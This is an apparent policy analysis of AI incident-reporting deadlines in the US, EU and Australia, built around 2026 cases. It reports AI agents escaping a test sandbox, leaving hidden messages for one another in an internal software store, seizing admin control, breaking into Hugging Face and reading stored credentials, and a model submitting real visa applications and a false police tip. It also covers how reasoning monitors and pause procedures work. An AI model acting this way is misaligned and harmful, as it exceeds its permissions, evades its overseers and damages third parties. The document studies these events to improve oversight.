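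The White House has used the strongest language. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice form, and when that failed to load, the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. The incident prompted a response that *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes as the first "action" of the Super Intelligence Force. President Trump had set up this task force days earlier under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

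In a public statement, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". RMF24's Polish account, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, adds that the task force called notification and repair a critical national security duty rather than an option. The warning also covered late reports, but the statement specified no penalties.

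A few days later the task force held its first formal meeting and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due around the end of January 2027.

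An unnamed official told Bloomberg that in November Michael was still working on the protocols with AI companies, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. At another meeting with the government in early December, the companies set dates for appointing internal teams, outside auditors and an oversight committee. None of the dates reported in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) is for incident reporting.

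Australia has gone further towards a law. In November 2026, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that they include "mandatory AI company reporting" of misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents. The recommendation may be weaker than that. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, relaying The Guardian, describes it as advice to consider mandatory reports within a set time.

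The Australian government plans to publish national standards, including a proper way to report incidents, by the end of 2026 and to introduce AI legislation in 2027. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, but HeadTopics notes that nobody has yet said how long they would have to report. Until the law passes, developers can stay silent about an incident without breaking any reporting rule.

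### When does "immediately" begin?

A requirement to report "immediately" needs a start event, just as a deadline in hours does. Anthropic's model submitted the visa applications between May and August, Anthropic detected the incidents in late September, and the public disclosure came in October. If the count starts at onset, the company was months late. If it starts at detection, the delay was between a few days and about two weeks. If it starts when staff finished working out what the model had done, the report might have been immediate. The White House statement, as Hoefer and RMF24 describe it, doesn't specify which start event applies.

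Ortega's 24-hour deadline leaves a smaller gap of the same kind. It runs from when the provider discovers that an incident has occurred, which could mean when it sees the event or when it concludes that the event weakens a claim. His example suggests the earlier point, because the six hours begin when the provider finds the misuse and include the time it spends checking its national security case. A statute would have to make that starting point explicit.

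Even with a clear start event, shortening the deadline has diminishing returns. In the weekend example, the developer detects the intrusion on Monday at 9:00, two days after onset. Assume that every deadline runs from that moment:

| Deadline from detection | Latest report | Time since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Tuesday, 9:00, two weeks later | 17 days |
| 72 hours | Thursday, 9:00 | 5 days |
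| 24 hours | Tuesday, 9:00 | 3 days |
| 1 hour | Monday, 10:00 | 2 days and 1 hour |

Shortening a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days, while shortening it from 24 hours to one saves less than a day. The argument for faster reporting is therefore strongest against California's general rule and weaker against New York's and Illinois's. Those two states might gain more by pressing developers to detect incidents sooner. In the case of the false tip in Philadelphia, Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip and then at most a few weeks to tell the police.

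A demand with no statute behind it is also hard to enforce. A large developer that misses New York's deadline knows the maximum fine, while one that ignores the White House risks a less predictable penalty. Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. That could cost a company far more than New York's fines. But companies know that an administration is unlikely to restrict a leading company's exports because a phone call came two days late.

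Threats can also delay the call to the government, because they make developers more afraid that a candid report will be used against them in court, a risk Hoefer also raises. Clayton has said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the Justice Department has formed its own task force, which plans to use its legal tools as a deterrent and to strengthen routine reporting on AI risks. A company that hears both messages has good reason to have its lawyers review the whole report before anyone contacts the government.

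### How an expectation can work before a law

Supporters of immediate disclosure can reply that conduct often changes before the law does. A handful of companies train the leading models, and they deal repeatedly with the same officials over contracts, exports and testing. If those officials have said they expect a call the same day and provided a phone number, an engineer who finds something alarming on a Sunday knows what to do. If the company doesn't call, someone there will have to defend that decision later.

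The Medicare case shows what can happen without such an arrangement. OpenAI discovered the June intrusion in August but notified Australia only on 10 September, through a low-level public email inbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, but that access evidently did not produce a prompt notice. A named contact and a clear instruction might have, and a government can provide both without legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

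Anthropic's disclosures in October give this reply some support. The company notified the government on its own initiative, though no statute required it to, and probably did so sooner after detection than OpenAI did. But it came forward before the White House made its demand, so the demand cannot be the reason. Public anger over the summer's incidents may be the reason, or the two companies may have different habits, but two cases are too few to tell.

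The government could at least act on the information. Clayton said that officials immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent it from happening again. They needed no new powers to say this, but they had no power to compel a company that refused.

By November the task force had begun to rely less on threats. At a White House meeting, its officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that companies would report serious ones. Bloomberg's source said existing standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. The proposal answers the lawyers' objection more directly than another warning would, but as described it is a recommendation to federal agencies and would not stop a private lawsuit or bind a state prosecutor.

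## The case that the developer's say over the start is the main weakness

A limit on liability might persuade a company to report sooner once it has decided that it has something to report, but it does little to hurry a company that is still deciding. Some people see the company's say over when the deadline starts as the main flaw in the laws, and they worry less about whether the deadline is 24 hours or 15 days.

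Hoefer illustrates the problem with the false homicide tip in Philadelphia, which he thinks points to at least three different reporting clocks. The police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic noticed anything. The dates of the tip and its detection are now public. But if a law counted from the date a company determined that an event was a reportable incident, outsiders normally couldn't see when the clock started, because companies make that determination in an internal meeting or a lawyer's memo.

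That hidden date can matter more than the time limit in the statute. Suppose the weekend intrusion is reportable and the developer's lawyers take three weeks from detection to reach a determination. A 24-hour limit counted from determination would make the report due on day 22, a week later than a 15-day limit counted from detection. A 12-day delay in reaching a determination cancels the gain from cutting a limit from 15 days to 72 hours. If the developer concludes that the event was never an incident, it sends no report for the authority to question.

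### What each wording lets a developer delay

California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer acting in good faith can spend time finding out whether a strange log entry is an intrusion, and then whether the intrusion meets the definition. If its engineers notice the entry on Monday and its lawyers finish checking the facts against the statute on Thursday, the company might honestly say that it discovered the critical safety incident on Thursday. A developer acting in bad faith can avoid discovering anything by leaving the logs of test runs unread, or by sending every worrying finding to lawyers who never write down a conclusion. The reporting rule doesn't cover what a developer should have known, so a regulator would have to prove what the company knew and when.

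The regulator would have a decent argument for the earlier date. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the 24-hour rule begins when a developer "discovers that" an incident poses an imminent risk, so the developer must first reach a conclusion about the risk. Under the general rule, the developer only has to discover the incident for the clock to start. Someone who finds a gas leak has discovered it before a technician measures it. The act also provides for amended reports, which suggests that the drafters expected some companies to file before they knew everything. A court could still side with the developer, since the act doesn't define "discover".

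When Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her memo described a limit of 72 hours from "having made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That wording alone would have been very weak, because a company could take weeks to reach a careful determination or dishonestly avoid ever making one. The regulator would have had to prove that the company had made a determination. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), adds a second start event, the developer's "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

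The addition removes most of the room for delay after detection. A regulator would need to show which facts reached the company and when, and that they would have led a reasonable person to believe an incident had happened. It wouldn't need to show that anyone at the company did believe it. A developer can still take time in good faith while the facts are ambiguous. It can also act in bad faith by stopping an investigation just short of the fact that would settle the matter, or by dividing the work so that no one person has all the facts. It can also dispute whose knowledge counts as the company's. For example, if an engineer on the night shift posts a warning in a chat channel, the developer could argue that the company learned of it only when the safety team read the message in the morning.

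Because "or" separates the two start events, a developer could also argue that meeting either deadline is enough. A report within 72 hours of a late determination would then be on time even if the facts had been clear two weeks earlier. But that reading would make the second start event pointless, since a developer could always choose the later date, and courts are reluctant to read a statute that way. Illinois avoids the argument by keeping only reasonable belief as a start event.

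Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, while the outer time limits run from when it becomes aware of the incident. Infor.pl's *AI popełniła poważny błąd*, a Polish guide to these rules, explains that a provider need not wait until it has removed every doubt. It also shows why an honest provider might need time, using a case in which an AI system produces a wrong result, an employee or another system relies on it, and a later decision causes harm. The provider then has to reconstruct what data the system received, who saw the result, how they understood it and what they did next.

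On a plain reading, the causal investigation can't push the report past the outer limit. But the Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm. A provider acting in bad faith could therefore claim that it knew about the harm but wasn't aware of a *serious incident* until it had confirmed the link, so the clock would start only after the investigation. To defeat that claim, a regulator would have to prove that the provider knew of the harm and had facts making its system a likely cause.

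The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 was open for consultation from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* notes that the draft gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction. This helps regulators, because a provider would struggle to argue that unexpected behaviour doesn't qualify.

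The draft, however, gives providers more to decide on fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, only infringements that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale are reportable. If a recruitment system rejects one applicant because of her surname, the provider must check how many other applicants the system treated the same way to learn whether this is a serious incident. The provider controls both the data and the pace of that check. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the Act's definition are undefined or vague. Companies object because they fear penalties for guessing wrong, but vague terms also help a company that would prefer not to report.

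*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that causation is the weakest part of the draft, because the draft assumes a single system, a single occurrence and a simple causal chain leading to harm. In the German fuel market, pricing algorithms that reacted to one another pushed prices up, though no one had arranged it. If something similar caused a reportable harm, each provider could examine its own system, find that it had worked as designed and honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

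Article 55 sets no fixed reporting period for general-purpose models, so a provider has none to extend by delaying its start. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement that a provider "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents. A regulator has to show that the delay was undue, so the provider's reasons for waiting become the main issue. The duty to keep track of and document incidents helps because it should leave records of when the provider first knew something was wrong.

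### Whether the 2026 break-ins were reportable

All of these start events depend on what counts as an incident. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. It was the most prominent AI incident of the year and damaged an outside company, yet lawyers disagreed about whether any law required OpenAI to report it.

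Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test the break-in against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Only California's law was in force at the time. The three parts that require actual harm don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. That leaves the part on deception, which has several conditions:

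- *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around its controls or monitoring.* The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public reporting didn't show whether they tried to hide what they did.
- *It did so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour.* Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met. OpenAI had designed the test to draw out hacking skills in a controlled setting, and there is no sign that it planned for an attack on a real company.
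- *It did so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.* This is the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability makes worse outcomes possible, but so do most improvements in AI models, and the break-in was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

They conclude that the answer is arguably no, and that even a successful claim would have yielded very little information. They wrote in July, before OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation came out, and more evidence of concealment could change their view of the first condition. Their wider complaint would still apply. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has materially increased, without a long investigation. Incident reporting is meant to produce that information, but under the definition a developer needs it before it can know that it has to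 report.

California officials have since said that the break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Wiener thinks the original draft would have been better. The July 2025 text of SB 53 had a wider category for loss of control and might have covered the break-in. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write of the three state laws that "No breakout so far has clearly met that bar."

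This is strong evidence that the definition is too narrow, but weaker evidence that the developer's discretion is the problem, because the state's own officials reached the conclusion that would have suited OpenAI. They apparently would not have started the reporting period even if they had the power to. However, they could consider the question only because the break-in was already public. When an incident is still secret, the developer classifies it alone and no official checks the result.

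The position in Europe is less settled. Fischer and Presta say the AI Act's definition arguably wouldn't cover the attack, because the attack caused none of the harms the definition lists. They link this point to an article in the legal publication Lawfare by Bastians and Herbosch (2026), *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. But according to the article's subtitle, the incident is reportable under the Act, though future incidents may not be. Bastians and Herbosch therefore shouldn't be counted among those who think OpenAI had no duty to report.

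The disagreement may come partly from relying on different texts. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, although Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding. The Code of Practice covers serious breaches too. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The office evidently thinks it has the authority to ask for more, but that isn't a ruling that the first report was compulsory.

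OpenAI could have made a credible legal argument for not reporting in both the United States and Europe. Another company in the same position might make that argument.

### Reasons to wait

As Hoefer notes, a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. The same information can show that the report was late. If a developer's lawyers had planned to count the deadline from the 17th, but its report says an engineer saw the agent using stolen login details on the 3rd, the developer has given the regulator the evidence it needs to show that the report was late. The company is therefore safest if it waits until everyone has agreed on the dates and then files a vague report.

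The legal stakes are lower in the United States than in the EU. Fischer and Presta think that companies in the United States mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into other systems. The main US computer crime statute requires proof that the attacker intentionally gained access without authorisation, and it is hard to identify a responsible party when an AI system acts on its own. Fear of prosecution is therefore probably a weaker reason for silence than company lawyers suggest, though victims could still sue for negligence. For the EU, Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the reporting rules, as well as possible civil claims. These fines encourage a company to report once it accepts that it has an incident, but they also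 discourage it from admitting on day 40 that the duty began on day 1.

Reputation matters even where no legal duty exists. Fischer and Presta recount that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They also report that OpenAI apologized to Australia for its handling of the Medicare intrusion and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

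The apology is the most direct evidence for the view that the delay comes from determining what happened. OpenAI knew something was wrong, but it waited to find out exactly what before it told the victim. It could have done so in good faith, and a conscientious legal department might do the same. But Australia had no reporting law, so the case can't show how OpenAI would have behaved under a statutory deadline that ran from reasonable belief. Neither the Google case nor the OpenAI case shows a company manipulating the event that starts the deadline under a law that bound it.

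A company about to sell shares has another reason to avoid announcing bad news. Anthropic filed for an initial public offering in October 2026, yet it disclosed its visa and police incidents that same month. Investors can later sue a company that hid a serious problem from them, so an offering may also encourage early disclosure. One case doesn't show which effect is stronger, and the pressure may be different for a company whose incident nobody else could discover.

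### The limits that already exist

Defenders of the present laws can say that this exaggerates the developer's control over when the deadline starts to run. New York and Illinois count from reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which a company can't postpone by refusing to hold a meeting. A large developer that reports late there risks a penalty. Employees who see their company withholding a report can go to the authorities themselves. If all three safeguards worked, a developer would rarely control the start in practice.

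The reasonable-belief test is the best of these safeguards, and it substantially weakens the case against New York and Illinois, because a developer that has seen the relevant facts has little room to delay. However, the test has no effect before detection, and it applies to the belief that a *critical safety incident* has occurred. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have had complete logs and still argued that no reasonable person would find materially increased catastrophic risk in them. The test therefore settles when the deadline starts to run for incidents that plainly qualify, but if it is unclear whether an incident qualifies, the developer judges first and probably no one else does.

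Penalties depend on proof, and the state forms collect little of it. They ask only for the date of the incident, not for when the developer detected it, first had grounds for a reasonable belief or made its determination. An official who receives a report on 20 March about an event on 1 March can't tell from the form whether the report is on time. The state would have to ask, and it would first need a reason to suspect something. The maximum fines are also small for companies of this size, though a public finding that a developer had concealed an incident might do it far more harm.

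California's whistleblower provisions for "covered employees" apply only to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the definition on FindLaw. An employee with that responsibility who sees a report stall has a protected way to raise the problem, but a network engineer who notices strange traffic from a training run may not be covered, even though the engineer might well see the problem first.

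People outside the company have even less protection. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law gives no protection from retaliation to companies that test models for developers. The Gemini incident shows that a model can break out while an outside lab is testing it. The lab's staff might know about it before anyone at the developer, but they depend on the developer for their next contract. LawAI also finds it unclear what happens after an employee or a company reports, which gives people less reason to risk their careers by reporting.

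### Ways to take the start out of the developer's hands

The simplest remedy would be to require three more dates on the form: when the event began, when the company detected it and when the company first suspected that it might be reportable. A developer could still give false dates, but it would be lying in writing, and its own logs could disprove the lie. Arnold and Llerena want answers to similar questions about the Hugging Face break-in, including how OpenAI detected it, how long that took and how quickly the company alerted those affected. They argue that agencies need the power to make detailed rules about what reports contain and to investigate afterwards. The text of New York's act published by the New York State Senate lists a section on rulemaking authority, which might let the new office add the dates without new legislation.

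Good records would make those dates easier to check. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve, and that sufficiently serious incidents and near misses be independently investigated. According to Hoefer, the voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October also call for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. A log that nobody can alter is the closest thing to independent evidence of when a developer first had the facts.

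None of this helps if a developer doesn't look for incidents. When the duty to report begins with knowledge, a developer has a reason not to find out. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If an assessment can trigger a duty to report but nothing sets a minimum standard for it, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. The answer is to require developers to look, and in August 2026 OpenAI itself proposed amending SB 53 to make them monitor their models during training and testing. Such a duty would limit detection time, and a regulator could penalise poor monitoring without proving what the company knew. It would also cost OpenAI less than a smaller rival, since a leading developer has to build such monitoring anyway after a summer of break-ins. That advantage is a weak reason to reject the proposal, though it does justify examining the details.

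GovAI would likewise extend reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and to near misses. Including near misses would make the start much easier to identify. If a developer has to report any escape from a test environment, the start is a technical event with a logged time, which leaves less room for legal debate. Arnold and Llerena would also broaden reporting. They would keep loss of control and deception as sufficient grounds for a report but no longer require them, and would add events that are unexpected, that show advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security.

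The October federal practices contain a definition closer to this. In Hoefer's account, a "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. The escape before the Hugging Face break-in would plainly have qualified, days before any lawyer had to consider catastrophic risk. Someone must still decide which actions are "significant". The definition also excludes cases caused primarily by an adversary directing the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, and ruling that out can take a long investigation. A developer could be required to report first and determine the cause later, but the practices are voluntary.

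A wider definition would bring in more reports, and this view differs most from the demand for speed in how soon it would require them. Arnold and Llerena think that a small subset of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response, while many others, including the Hugging Face break-in, may allow a more relaxed timetable. Where quick reporting would hinder containment, they would accept a simple notice first and a full report after the event. They would allow some hours of delay in exchange for a rule that covers the events that matter. Such a rule is better for learning from incidents than for warning about them, and officials who wanted to alert other possible victims of the same agents would still need the simple notice quickly.

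Other proposals would give developers a reason to report early and honestly. GovAI recommends pilot safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that do so. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed in 2024 that developers be shielded from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggested a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. In Europe, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, though that falls well short of immunity.

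A safe harbour would work best here if its protection depended on the time since detection. A developer that reported within a day of first noticing the event would get full protection, and one that waited for a formal determination would get less or none. Developers would then have a reason to choose the earliest defensible start date, whereas now they have a reason to choose the latest. They would still gain nothing from reporting an incident that they expected nobody else to find.

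In that last case, someone other than the developer needs to report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in 2024 combining mandatory reporting by companies with voluntary reporting and an accessible channel for the public. Wei and Heim include users, victims and others with knowledge of an incident among the possible reporters. The record of 2026 supports them, since the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and breached companies as well as from the developers, as GovAI notes. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

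The state acts already let members of the public file a report, but they lack a follow-up step. If the agency had to forward a credible report to the developer at once and ask for an answer, the developer could no longer say that it hadn't learned the facts, and a regulator could prove the start event with the agency's dated email. The victim would need to know which developer to name, though. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public didn't know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward. GovAI's call for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions addresses this problem. Without them, an agency could receive a prompt and accurate report from a victim and not know which developer to send it to.

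## How fast AI incidents have run compared with the deadlines

OpenAI took a week to learn that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were its own, and by then the attack was over. In most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026, the agent had likewise finished before its developer noticed anything, so even an instant report could not have interrupted it. In the Australian Medicare case, however, OpenAI knew about the intrusion for between 10 and 40 days before it told the government, so a shorter deadline would have helped.

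Six incidents have public dates for at least some of the steps from onset to publication:

| Incident (2026) | Onset | End | Detection | Notice to victim or authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July (8 or 9 July on wider counts) | 13 July | About 13 July by Hugging Face; 19 July by OpenAI | OpenAI tells Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
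| OpenAI agent enters the Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | August | 10 September | After the notice |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | April for the earliest | Unclear, but one malicious software package was online for about an hour | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Unclear | About July | Unclear | September |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | July | Late September | Early October | October |
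| Anthropic model submits visa applications | May | August | Late September | Late September or early October | October |

The dates for the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins are the best documented. They come from the companies and from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Public accounts of the other cases often give only a month. The July date for Google is an inference from Fischer and Presta's statement that the company took nearly two months to tell the public.

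### When the Hugging Face attack began and ended

Sources give different start dates for the attack because they count from different events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the wider incident from test runs that OpenAI began launching on 7 July. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when agents in those tests escaped their closed environment and reached the public internet. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (all times here are UTC).

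Hugging Face starts its count early because the agents first took over a third party's system and used it as a base. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, they then spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. METR and OpenAI both date the attack on Hugging Face's own systems from Saturday 11 July, so the incident began two days later for Hugging Face than for the third party.

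The agents moved quickly once they had access. According to OpenAI's log, they extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, were running their own commands there at 16:07, and held keys to several other internal systems by about 20:00. They copied source code shortly after midnight on 13 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that the agents went from one foothold to full control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions, an average of more than 160 an hour over the whole four-and-a-half-day campaign. The Decoder assigns the same number to two and a half days, which would make the average nearly 300 an hour.

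It is less clear what stopped the agents. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. But METR found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for a reason it could not identify. Some of the roughly 700 agents in the attack may have run out of time. The attack might have lasted longer if OpenAI had scheduled its tests differently, so two and a half days is a poor guide to how long the next attack will last.

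The attack also fell on a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, gives the detection date only as "earlier this week". The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

### The deadlines counted from OpenAI's discovery

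OpenAI discovered by coincidence that it and Hugging Face had been investigating the same incident. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them.

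The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI made the link on 20 July. If a reporting law had applied and its deadline had run from 20 July, the reporting period would have started a week after the attack ended.

| Deadline | Latest report | Time since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 20 July | 7 days |
| 24 hours | 21 July | 8 days |
| 72 hours | 23 July | 10 days |
| 15 days | 4 August | 22 days |

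The calculation is hypothetical, because New York's and Illinois's laws were not in force and the break-in arguably fell outside all three state definitions.

A report filed at any deadline in the table would have come too late to warn anyone about this attack. OpenAI acted faster than most of these deadlines require, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Counting from the alert on 19 July instead would make each deadline one day earlier, which would still be too late.

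Public authorities also knew about the attack already, because Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. But Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it. A report from OpenAI would have told officials whose agents they were dealing with, and so who could switch them off.

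That information still had some value after 13 July because the agents later got further into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, in the hours after the alert, they gained control of part of its research infrastructure and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If OpenAI had known on 13 July that its agents had broken into another company, it would presumably have stopped the tests then and prevented the 19 July intrusion.

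Hugging Face might have been able to alert OpenAI. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. It is not public when they found it or whether they could have recognised it sooner. A call to OpenAI could have saved several days, but no reporting law requires a victim to make one, and a victim may reasonably hesitate to accuse a company based on a server name alone.

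### What faster detection would have changed

The deadlines fail here because they start so late. If OpenAI had detected the break-in the moment it began, at 04:38 on 11 July, a 24-hour limit would have expired at 04:38 on 12 July, about 34 hours before the attack ended and before the agents had copied the source code. A 72-hour limit, the general deadline in New York and Illinois, would have expired on 14 July, about 14 hours after the attack ended. That is too long for an attack this fast, even with immediate detection.

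Since the break-in, OpenAI has extended a system that monitors its models' written reasoning as they work, and it says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI was assessing its own product and already knew what the system needed to find. If the claim is right, a 24-hour report would have been due just before the break-in, a 72-hour report during its final hours, and a 15-day report around 25 July.

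But the person who received that alert could have done more by pausing the activity than by writing a report. Under its new procedure, OpenAI lets responders to the most severe alerts end the experiment themselves, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A pause on 10 July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An outside authority would have mattered mainly if the pause had failed, or if the agents had already left something running on other people's computers.

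### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving messages for one another in an internal software store since 12 May. On 26 May they found a way to reach the internet through it, and around that time an internal team saw the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and recognised that the agents were using the software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

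On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the store and caused an outage, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline, fixed the weakness they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents had a new message board by 8 July.

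If OpenAI had owed a report on any of these discoveries, the latest dates would have been:

| What staff saw | Date | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | About 26 May | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Agents scanning the internal network | 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| An internal software store under unauthorised control | 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |

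Seven of the nine dates fall before the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July. The agents took two months to get to where they could attack Hugging Face, then did most of the damage in a weekend. The 72-hour limit is too slow for the attack itself but fast enough for all three warnings. Even California's 15 days would have been enough for the discovery in May.

These events were at most near misses under the state laws, which therefore did not require a report. It is also unclear what an official would have done with one. A report on 8 July would probably have said that some agents had misused an internal system and that OpenAI had repaired it. OpenAI's own engineers believed that, and they knew the system far better than any official did. The official might have asked why the agents wanted the software store and whether they had another way out, or might have filed the report and taken no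 further action.

A duty to report could still have changed what happened inside the company. OpenAI says responders identified a message board on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that it existed or why it mattered. Someone who had to describe the incident to a state agency might have connected the two findings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

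These dates come from OpenAI, and METR cannot confirm them because its investigation did not cover the company's detection and response. OpenAI had little reason to invent three missed warnings, though it could have left out others.

### Weeks of silence over Medicare

In the Medicare case, a reporting deadline could have shortened OpenAI's delay after detection. OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion between 10 and 40 days after discovering it, depending on the exact day of discovery in August, which isn't public.

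A 24-hour limit counted from discovery would have brought the notice forward by nine to 39 days, and a 72-hour limit by seven to 37 days. A 15-day limit would have brought it forward by up to 25 days if OpenAI made the discovery early in August, and not at all if it made the discovery after 26 August. The choice of deadline made no difference to the Hugging Face attack, but here it could have decided whether the Australian government heard in early August or in mid-September.

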